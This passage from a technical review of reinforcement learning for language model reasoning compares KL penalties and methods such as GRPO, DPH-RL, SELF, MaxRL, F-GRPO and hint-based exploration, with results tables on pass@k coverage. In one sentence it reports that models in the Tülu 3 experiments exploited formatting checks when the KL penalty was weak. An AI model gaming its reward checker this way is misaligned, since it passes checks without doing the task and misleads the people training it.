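Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. GRPO's usual penalty puts K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of a forward KL, so many runs that report a reverse KL penalty have followed the gradient of a forward one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO also makes an error when the rollouts come from a slightly older model, because it corrects the reward term for the difference but not the penalty.

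Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with both stable versions. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher average accuracy than the other version, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. A larger β lowered accuracy with either version. These scores measure single attempts, so they don't show which version preserves more of the model's rare solutions.

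### Experiments with and without the penalty

Nguyen and colleagues argue that reverse KL contributes to the loss of coverage by favouring the base model's most likely answers. But they trained their GRPO models with β = 0, so the losses they measured aren't evidence against the penalty. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises the probability of rare correct answers along with common ones, which contradicts the strong form of their claim. Their argument is better supported for finite samples, where the penalty does little for solutions that have stopped appearing.

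Zhou made a more direct comparison on Omni-MATH, with one run per setting.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.035 | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 points |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied output | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 points |
| GRPO without a penalty, stopped at step 300 | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 points |

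The penalty cut the loss on boundary problems by more than half but lowered single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by 1.2 points. Overall coverage ended slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Stopping early protected boundary problems about as well without lowering pass@1, so the penalty may have helped mainly by slowing training. Zhou tried only one penalty strength (β).

It's also unclear what this run tested. Zhou's penalty is the plain log-ratio divided by the answer's length, included as a term in the loss. If the software differentiated that term directly, Shah and colleagues' result implies that it would not, on average, pull the model toward the base model, apart from a side effect of dividing by length. Given this uncertainty and the inconsistent counts elsewhere in Zhou's study, the 21-point improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

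*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) tested a stronger penalty on models that write formal proofs. Raising β to 0.1 and changing nothing else stopped coverage from falling, but the trained model did little better than the base model. The paper suggests that the updates still failed to make low-probability correct proofs more likely. This trade-off is expected from the optimum, though the penalty was a term in GRPO's loss and so may have acted as a forward KL.

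*APO* (2025) found instead that the penalty's effect changed during training in models that reason about images. A model trained without the penalty learned faster and was ahead at most training steps on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Later its score began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising, so a short run can make the penalty look purely harmful. *APO* attributes the decline to the forgetting of earlier knowledge. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout.

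### Why recent recipes leave it out

The KL penalty came to RLVR from training on human preferences. There, the reward comes from another neural network, whose scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data, which is a good reason to keep the model being trained near its starting point. An automatic checker is harder to fool, but Mroueh notes that models in the Tülu 3 experiments exploited formatting checks when the penalty was weak.

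*DAPO* (2025) gives a further reason for removing the penalty. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting distribution, so *DAPO* considers the restriction unnecessary. The penalty can also exceed the reward on long answers, because the divergence between whole answers is a sum over tokens. If each token contributes just 0.01 nats, an answer of 4,000 tokens contributes 40. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 1.6, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The minimum divergence needed to master a problem, ln(1/p), is far smaller than 40 nats, but real training also changes style and length, which adds to the divergence.

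By 2026, leaving the penalty out had become common in training for models that use tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. But open-instruct, a public training codebase, still has a setting of β = 0.05.

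According to Lambert, engineers now worry more about the gap between the model that wrote the rollouts and the model being updated than about distance from the base model. In long tasks with many tool calls, the two can differ noticeably, which destabilises training. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens to which the two assign probabilities that differ too much. This limits the distance from the recent sampling model but does nothing to preserve what the original base model could solve.

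A penalty toward the base model can still help when rollouts are stale. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown puzzle with samples from versions of the model up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but both forms of the penalty that had worked before stabilised it with a β of only 0.005.

Even without the penalty, on-policy sampling tends to keep the model close to the original, because each update starts from text the model already writes. Lambert describes research by Shenfeld and colleagues showing that, among models that perform equally well on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning tend to stay closer to the original than those trained on outside examples. This is only a tendency, since in the three-output example plain policy gradient doesn't reach the always-correct distribution closest to the original.

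Some methods, including ProRL and that of Zhang and colleagues, keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, each stage would multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2, a problem with an initial success rate of 0.001 would reach 0.13 after the first stage and 0.96 after the second. However, after each replacement, the penalty no longer pushes the model to recover solutions it has stopped producing, because the new reference doesn't produce them either.

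## Do other ways of anchoring to the base model protect hard problems better?

The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's samples, so it does little to preserve a solution once that model has stopped producing it. The forward KL averages over the base model's samples, which researchers can draw once before training and reuse. Minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those saved answers. If the base model solved a problem in 2% of attempts, about 2% of the saved answers to that problem are correct, however far the trained model drifts.

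In the one-logit model, a forward KL penalty moves the logit at a rate of β(p₀ − p), where p₀ is the base model's success probability. Suppose β is 0.2 and p has fallen from p₀ = 0.02 to 0.0001. Reward and penalty together then push the logit up at a rate of 0.0041, compared with 0.0002 under the reverse KL. Eight samples from the base model have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, compared with 0.08% for eight from the trained model.

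The other 98% of the saved answers are wrong, so the penalty also preserves mistakes. If the base model solves a boundary problem once in 500 attempts, there is a 98% chance that all eight saved answers are wrong.

*ARMOR* (2026) tracked forward and reverse KL in runs with reverse KL penalties of different strengths. Increasing the penalty weight β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* concludes that the models were dropping useful reasoning paths. The forward KL alone can't show that the dropped paths were useful, because it is also high when a model drops only wrong answers.

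### The best distribution under forward KL

With the forward KL, training maximises

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

At the optimum, raising any answer's probability slightly must bring the same benefit, which we call λ. This gives r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) = λ, and therefore the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues report:

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When rewards are either 1 or 0, λ is the larger solution of λ² − (1 + β)λ + β(1 − p₀) = 0. The table compares the success probability at this optimum with that under reverse KL.

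| Base success probability | Reverse KL, β = 0.2 | Forward KL, β = 0.2 | Reverse KL, β = 0.04 | Forward KL, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.80 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.80 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

Under forward KL, the probability of solving a hard problem ends near 1 − β, however hard the problem is. The penalty for eliminating an answer completely is infinite, so some probability always stays on the base model's mistakes. At β = 0.2, the forward KL optimum is much better than the reverse KL optimum for the hardest problems and worse for the easy ones, while at β = 0.04 the reverse KL optimum is better in every row. The same β doesn't make both penalties equally strong, so neither direction is better in general.

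Both optima keep the base model's proportions among correct answers. In the earlier three-output example, forward KL with β = 0.2 gives the common solution a probability of 0.812, the rare one 0.135 and the wrong answer 0.052, so the common solution is still 6 times as likely as the rare one.

The two penalties differ more in how far an answer's probability can fall. With rewards between 0 and 1, the forward KL optimum keeps each answer's probability at or above β/(1 + β) times its base value, and the reverse KL optimum keeps it at or above e^(−1/β) times that value. At β = 0.04, these factors are 1/26 and about 10⁻¹¹.

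### Rehearsing easy problems

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply the anchor only to problems the base model usually solves. Their method, DPH-RL, draws eight answers to each problem from the base model and puts problems with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) in a rehearsal set. On these problems, DPH-RL uses no reward and only trains the model to keep saved correct answers likely. On the rest, it trains the model for reward without a KL penalty, because Li and colleagues expect an anchor to hold back exploration there.

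One version uses the forward KL, and another uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. JS protects lost answers only weakly. When an answer has fallen to 1/200 of its base probability, a saved copy pushes it up only about 1% as hard as it would under forward KL. This weakness matters less in DPH-RL because its saved answers come from problems with plenty of correct solutions.

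Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They tested it on BIRD (the training task), Spider (a second set of database questions) and mathematics. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

| Model | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
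| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL scored almost the same with 16 attempts, and both scored below the base model. Forward KL did better on Spider and in mathematics, so its clearest benefit was less forgetting outside the training task. We can learn little about boundary problems from 16 attempts, but DPH-RL also scored higher than reverse KL on BIRD with up to 256 attempts.

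DPH-RL also stops rewarding easy problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. A further test helps to separate the two changes by varying the weight of the JS anchor. Pass@16 on BIRD was 68.1% with a weight of 0.01, about the same as GRPO's, and 72.4% with a weight of 0.2. Both runs withheld reward from the same easy problems, so the difference must come from the anchor or from random variation between runs.

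Li and colleagues also applied both the reward and the JS anchor to all 8,958 training problems. The saved answers then included rare successes on hard problems. Pass@16 rose to 76.6% on BIRD, the only result in this comparison above the base model's, and to 90.3% on Spider. But single-attempt accuracy on BIRD was 57.4%, lower than with plain GRPO. Li and colleagues advise against this setting, partly because a model can do well by copying the one saved solution. *SAGE* describes a similar trade-off across earlier work, in which weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

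When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average pass@k was 65.4% for the base model, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL. On AIME 2025, however, the base model solved 17 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 15 for forward KL and 12 for reverse KL.

### Skipping easy problems

SELF, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, rewards the model only on problems where its single most likely answer is wrong. A forward KL penalty with β = 0.0001 is meant to preserve the model's existing knowledge. The table shows percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Coverage is pass@k, with k = 1,024 on the two AIME sets and about 250 on the other two.

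| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, SELF | Coverage, base | Coverage, GRPO | Coverage, SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.1 | 29.1 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.0 | 37.7 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.5 | 20.8 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 63.0 |

SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher coverage than the base model in nine. This is a substantial improvement, with at most a small loss in single-attempt accuracy. But the main results compare only the full method with GRPO, which had no KL penalty, so they don't show how much each of SELF's two changes contributed.

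The penalty is also very weak. In the one-logit model, its upward push on a solution with a base probability of 0.02 is at most 0.000002. This exceeds the reward's push only after the success probability has fallen below about 0.000002. Skipping easy problems may therefore have accounted for most of the protection of hard problems, although one logit is a crude approximation of an answer with thousands of tokens.

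### Holding hard problems in place

Zhou's *Per-Problem Base Anchoring* does the opposite of DPH-RL and anchors the hard problems. It draws eight answers to each training problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem receives ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the model gets no reward on that problem, only a KL penalty with a weight of 1. About 70% of the training problems fell into this second group.

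Across three runs, the number of boundary problems that the model stopped solving fell from 654 with GRPO to 91. Pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose from 25.1% to 29.0%, and pass@256 rose from 68.3% to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%. Zhou also ran single tests of other ways to treat the protected problems:

| Treatment | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all problems | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
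| Drop the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 points |
| Anchor the protected problems | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 points |
| Anchor a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 points |

Zhou's penalty is a reverse KL on the current model's samples, so these results, if they hold, don't support forward KL. The method also has a drawback for hard problems, because the model gets no reward on a protected problem even if it begins to solve it. A problem with a base success probability of 0.05 has a 66% chance of being protected.

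The figures need replication. Zhou reports 91 lost boundary problems but only 73 losses across all levels of difficulty, a contradiction like the one in the GRPO counts. The penalty is also the same log-ratio as in Zhou's ordinary KL run, so it may barely pull the model toward the base model. If so, it's hard to see why anchoring would do 14 points better than dropping the problems.

### Training toward the base model's correct answers

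*Whatever Remains Must Be True* uses a target distribution that gives wrong answers a probability of zero and keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. In the three-output example, the target is 0.857 for the common solution and 0.143 for the rare one. The reverse KL optimum approaches this distribution as β goes to zero.

Training then minimises a divergence from the target. A setting α chooses the divergence, from forward KL at α = 0 to nearly reverse KL just below α = 1. Each sampled answer earns

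(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. Suppose training has moved the three outputs to 0.961, 0.029 and 0.010. The rewards are then:

| α | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | +3.9 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.08 | +2.3 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1 |

A low α pushes the neglected solution back up, while a value near 1 treats all correct answers alike, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

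The method's developers tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. They trained the model on about 10,000 theorems and sampled 256 proof attempts for each of 200 others. The base model proved 45 of these 200 in fewer than 20% of attempts. The table shows what happened to those 45, where "mastered" means a success rate of at least 80%.

| Training | Hard theorems lost | Hard theorems mastered | Theorems newly proved |
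|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| α = 0.999 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| α = 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GRPO, reverse KL with β = 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

With GRPO, the model mastered 18 hard theorems and lost 21. Setting α to 0.25 prevented most of the losses and raised 14 hard theorems to a success rate between 20% and 80%, but the model mastered none. A strong reverse KL penalty prevented as many losses and raised eight to that range. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity. The evidence comes from one model and one task.

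The answers in this method come from the current model, even at α = 0. If a solution never appears among them, there is nothing to reward, and if it appears once after becoming very rare, the limit of 10 reduces its weight. Sampling from the target would avoid this. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls such sampling intractable, but with a right-or-wrong checker it only requires drawing answers from the base model and keeping the correct ones. Training on a fixed set of these is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. However, finding correct answers to hard problems can take many samples.

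### Changing the reward or the reference

MARA, the reward adjustment proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, also changes the target, but it makes good answers equally likely instead of keeping their base proportions. They report that it works with either KL direction, but the simple bonus equalises answers only under reverse KL. In the three-output example with β = 0.2, using the same bonus with forward KL would give the rare solution a probability of 0.65 and the common one 0.31. A second version of MARA, which also adjusts the reference probabilities, equalises the two under forward KL.

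ProRL's periodic resets of the reference model would raise success rates about as much under forward KL as under reverse KL. At the exact optimum with β = 0.2, two stages would raise a success probability of 0.001 to about 0.97 under forward KL and 0.96 under reverse KL. But each reset would replace the saved base-model answers with answers from the current model, so the anchor would lose any solution the model had lost before the reset. ProRL combines resets with unusually long training, so we can't tell from its results how much the resets contribute.

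### Does forward KL prevent collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a forward KL penalty need not protect hard problems better, because its optimum never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward. They also prove that the gradient of the penalised objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers every likely answer doesn't apply. These are sound reasons not to expect correct answers to become equally probable, but they don't imply that forward KL loses correct answers the base model already gives, because the optimum raises the probability of all of them.

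Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make a broader argument about *strategies*, groups of answers whose probabilities respond similarly to updates. They derive two results:

- Under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem.
- A model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to remain accurate.

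They conclude that training must eventually destroy accuracy, but the second result is too weak to support this. It holds only up to a constant that depends on each strategy's minimum starting share, and that share already limits how many strategies there can be. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an accurate model with one good strategy per problem.

A third theorem shows that the optimum under a KL or JS penalty puts nearly all probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β. The remaining probability can still be large enough for repeated sampling to find other strategies. Suppose the base model uses two strategies equally often, one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 80%, and β is 0.001. The reverse KL optimum gives the weaker strategy a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, while the forward KL optimum gives it 0.5%. Both optima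 count as concentrated, but under forward KL a user who draws 256 answers has a 72% chance of seeing the weaker strategy at least once.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on AIME 2026 eventually dropped abruptly under every standard recipe, including GRPO with a KL or JS penalty. This late drop in single-attempt accuracy is different from the gradual loss of coverage that occurs while single-attempt accuracy is still rising. They also acknowledge earlier evidence that forward KL and JS preserve diversity better than the usual penalty.

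An alternative, Mesh Learning, has another language model suggest four solution methods for each problem. A balancing term then stops any method's probability from growing much faster than the others' relative to the starting model. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing term seems to matter.

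Shah and colleagues' finding that reverse KL gave higher single-attempt accuracy in mathematics also counts against forward KL, but both of their versions used text written by the trained model. Lambert says that the source of the samples sets the direction of the KL, which is true of the standard methods but not of all those compared here:

| Method | Anchor | Source of the anchor's samples | Problems with an anchor |
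|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's usual penalty | Forward KL at each token | Current model | All |
| DPH-RL | Forward KL or JS | Base model | Nearly mastered |
| SELF | Forward KL | Base model | All |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring | Reverse KL | Current model | Unsolved in eight base samples |
| Filtered target | Adjustable | Current model, reweighted | All |

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the optimal distribution with the answers that training uses to approach it. GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas, Huang and colleagues' penalty theorem, and MARA all concern the optimal distribution. The DPH-RL and SELF experiments come closer to testing the effect of the answers used, because both methods keep returning to what the base model wrote, but neither isolates that effect. A direct test would train on the same problems with the same divergence, once with saved base-model answers and once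 with the current model's, and track problems that the base model solves about once in a hundred attempts.

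## Can training be redirected toward unsolved problems?

An anchor can at best keep solutions the base model already had. To help a model learn new ones, researchers have changed how much weight each problem gets, which problems enter a batch, what the model samples, and how they estimate the gradient. Most of these changes help with problems the model occasionally solves, but few help when every rollout is wrong.

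### Giving rare successes more weight

Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average of p. If it maximised the average of ln p instead, the chain rule would give

∇ ln p = (1/p) · ∇p

so a problem with p = 0.01 would count 100 times as much as before. In the one-logit model, ∇p is p(1 − p). Dividing by p cancels the factor that makes hard problems slow and leaves 1 − p, the speed of supervised training.

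Nobody knows p, and dividing by an estimate of it fails when the estimate is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a simple estimator called MaxRL. Like REINFORCE, it adds up ∇log π over the correct rollouts, but it divides by the number of correct rollouts instead of the group size N. If no rollout is correct, it makes no update.

With a finite group, this maximises something between p and ln p. The logarithm has the series

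ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k, so

∇ ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series for ln p. Tajwar and colleagues prove that MaxRL with N rollouts follows the gradient of the first N terms on average. The version they use in practice also subtracts a baseline and follows the first N − 1 terms. Using the first N terms multiplies a problem's ordinary gradient by [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p, which is close to 1/p when p is well above 1/N and never exceeds N. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to ln p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

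The next table shows how far one group of eight moves the logit in the one-logit model. It includes F-GRPO, which reduces the weight of easy problems, at its usual setting of γ = 0.5.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Policy gradient | GRPO | F-GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
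| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight attempts, GRPO moves the logit equally far after one success or seven, while MaxRL moves it seven times as far after one success as after seven. But none of the methods moves it when all eight attempts fail. When the success probability p is far below 1/8, MaxRL's average movement is about 7p, so it still shrinks in proportion to p. Lowering the starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies MaxRL's training time by about 40, compared with 61 for GRPO with the same group size.

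Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL by training a small transformer to find its way through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze outperformed RLOO (a plain policy gradient with a group baseline) with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. They also trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on the same GSM8K problems for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and their pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook both after about 30 epochs, and kept its pass@k above the base model's for much of the run.

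MaxRL and GRPO were also compared by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, with similar or better pass@1. GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. MaxRL needs no outside solutions or extra rollouts, so it is among the remedies that require the fewest additional resources. The same gains have not yet been shown on larger models.

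MaxRL has two limits that these averages don't show. It gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO, so an answer that is correct by luck despite bad reasoning also gets more weight. It also gives every correct rollout on a problem the same weight, so it does not stop a common solution from displacing a rare one. Inverse probability scaling addresses this second limit.

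### Maximising pass@k directly

Another option is to train on pass@k itself. Its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, so the logit moves at a rate of k · p(1 − p)^k. This rate is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 0.11 for k = 8. With k = 8, a problem with p = 0.01 gets almost five times as much signal as one with p = 0.5, whereas plain policy gradient gives it about 1/25 as much. The rate is still zero for problems the model never solves (p = 0).

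Qu and colleagues tried this on their hard problems. As they raised k, the model solved fewer of the problems and its average reward fell.

Part of the reason is how the estimator distributes reward. In a group of n rollouts, each correct one gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts, picked at random, include a success. With n = 8, k = 4 and one success, the correct rollout gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.21. With k = 8 and one success, every rollout gets 1, so subtracting the group's mean would leave no signal. The gradient is correct on average, but the rewards barely distinguish a rare success from the failures in its group.

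This result concerns problems the model has almost no chance of solving, so it doesn't show how pass@k training would do on boundary problems, where the formula predicts the most benefit.

### Turning down easy problems

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, multiply every GRPO advantage on a problem by

(1 − share of correct rollouts)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group with seven successes out of eight keeps 35% of its usual weight and a group with one success keeps 94%.

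Their starting point is the chance that an update happens without the model having sampled a particular rare solution. Let μ be the success probability and τ the part of it that belongs to the rare solution. For a group of N, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, this is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. The common sizes in between do the most harm, because very small groups often give no signal and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

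Results for Qwen2.5-7B follow that pattern. The table gives percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and over three tests of science, logic and instruction following.

| Training | pass@1, mathematics | pass@256, mathematics | pass@256, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
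| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

F-GRPO matched the coverage of GRPO with groups of 32 while using a quarter of the rollouts. It also worked when added to two other algorithms and when applied to two other models. Across all nine combinations of algorithm and model, pass@256 in mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points, and pass@1 never fell.

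F-GRPO shrinks many updates, so as a control, Plyusov and colleagues ran GRPO with the learning rate reduced by the same average amount. That alone produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points F-GRPO gained in mathematics, so most of the mathematics gain may come from smaller updates rather than from training on different problems. On the other tests, the lower learning rate produced only 2.0 of the 7.4 points, so the reweighting seems to matter more there.

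F-GRPO only brought mathematics coverage back to about the base model's level. It reduces the weight of solved problems but provides no new training signal for unsolved ones.

In one maze experiment, each maze had a single accepted route, so the model had no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still fell during training with GRPO, and F-GRPO ended with a higher pass@k than GRPO at every group size. Coverage therefore falls partly because the model stops solving some problems entirely, which reweighting problems can address.

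### Learning mainly from wrong answers

A group of answers that are all wrong can still affect the model if each one receives a reward of −1 and no baseline is subtracted. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed putting most of the weight on these penalties. Chen and colleagues tested a version that keeps the full penalty for wrong answers but reduces the reward for right ones to 0.3.

Rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a baseline, so the average gradient is the same. The difference appears in individual samples. In the three-output example (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3), the log-probability of the rare solution changes as follows for a small step:

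| Sampled answer | Change if only successes earn reward | Change if only failures earn a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Common correct | −0.24 | 0 |
| Rare correct | +1.26 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.06 |
| Average | −0.018 | −0.018 |

Rewarding only successes and penalizing only failures have the same average effect. But when only successes are rewarded, the rare solution loses probability in most updates and depends on large gains in the occasional updates where the model samples it. When only failures are penalized, its probability declines slowly, whether or not the model samples it. Penalizing only failures is therefore safer when there are few rollouts per problem.

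Penalising wrong answers does little for a problem the model never solves. In the one-logit model, a group of attempts that are all wrong raises the logit by p, the probability of solving the problem, so at p = 0.002 the logit rises by only 0.002. Any larger effect has to come from making the model's attempts more varied or from changes that carry over from other problems.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with several others in their 20-epoch runs. The percentages are again averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench.

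| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| REINFORCE | 37.7 | 70.6 |
| Mainly wrong answers | 38.7 | 75.8 |
| Mainly wrong answers, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.2 | 78.4 |
| Mainly wrong answers, skipping problems solved in 6 or more of 8 rollouts | 36.5 | 79.0 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 79.8 |

Emphasising wrong answers saved about five of the nine points of coverage that REINFORCE lost, at no cost in pass@1.

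### Choosing which problems to train on

Training can also leave some problems out. *Dynamic sampling*, part of the DAPO recipe, discards every group whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling other problems until the batch is full. It discards a smaller share of groups when the groups are larger. On Big-Math, the mathematics dataset in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 44% of problems give no signal with groups of 8, compared with 17% with groups of 64. Filling a batch with groups of 8 therefore takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts as it would if none were discarded.

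This makes each update less noisy, but it doesn't redirect training. The discarded groups contributed nothing to the update, so the remaining problems keep the same weights relative to one another. The replacement rollouts also go to other problems rather than to further attempts at the ones the model failed. This excludes many problems for a model like the one Qu and colleagues used, which solved fewer than half the problems in DAPO's own training set in 32 attempts at each.

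Bayesian Boundary Gating, from Chen and colleagues, does shift the weights. It multiplies each problem's update by the expected benefit described earlier, with k = 16 instead of 256. The weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. With four or more, the weight falls below a threshold and the method skips the problem. The method also uses the reduced reward of 0.3 for right answers, so it still trains on penalties alone when a problem has no successes.

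The method kept coverage at the base model's level on Minerva and OlympiadBench (last row of the table above). On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The simpler options in the table came close on the first two benchmarks. Skipping problems that the model solved in at least six of eight rollouts gave 79.0%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from not training on problems the model has nearly mastered. SELF similarly skips problems that the base model's most likely answer already solves.

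Bayesian Boundary Gating trades away some single-attempt accuracy. Its pass@1 was 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 77.5%. The method also has to generate rollouts for a problem before it can determine whether to skip it, so it saves computation only in the update step.

### Starting from part of a solution

Giving correct answers more weight won't help if the model can't find one. Qu and colleagues therefore change what the model samples. Their method, *privileged on-policy exploration* (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a known solution and has it finish the problem.

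For each hard problem, one method takes a solution written by a person or another reliable source and cuts it off at several evenly spaced points. It picks the shortest beginning from which the untrained model succeeds at least once, or a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution if none works. The prompt includes this partial solution as a hint and tells the model to study it and continue from where it stops. Training then uses equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model generates everything after the hint itself and is never trained to reproduce the hint.

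Before settling on hints, Qu and colleagues tried standard ways of encouraging exploration on the same problems. They added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for less predictable text, and later loosened the upper cap on probability ratios so that a rare success could have a larger effect. Each method made the model's output more random without helping it solve more problems. They suggest that with the looser cap, a single large step makes some words of the rare solution more likely without teaching the model the whole solution, and mostly weakens the choices it was confident about.

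Hints did help. The table compares pass@16 with and without them, always testing the model on the original problems:

| Training set | Hard problems, no hints | Hard problems, hints | HMMT 2025, no hints | HMMT 2025, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard problems | 32.9% | 42.5% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Plus 256 easy ones | 23.8% | 38.9% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| Plus 1,000 easy ones | 25.1% | 36.4% | 60.1% | 70.4% |

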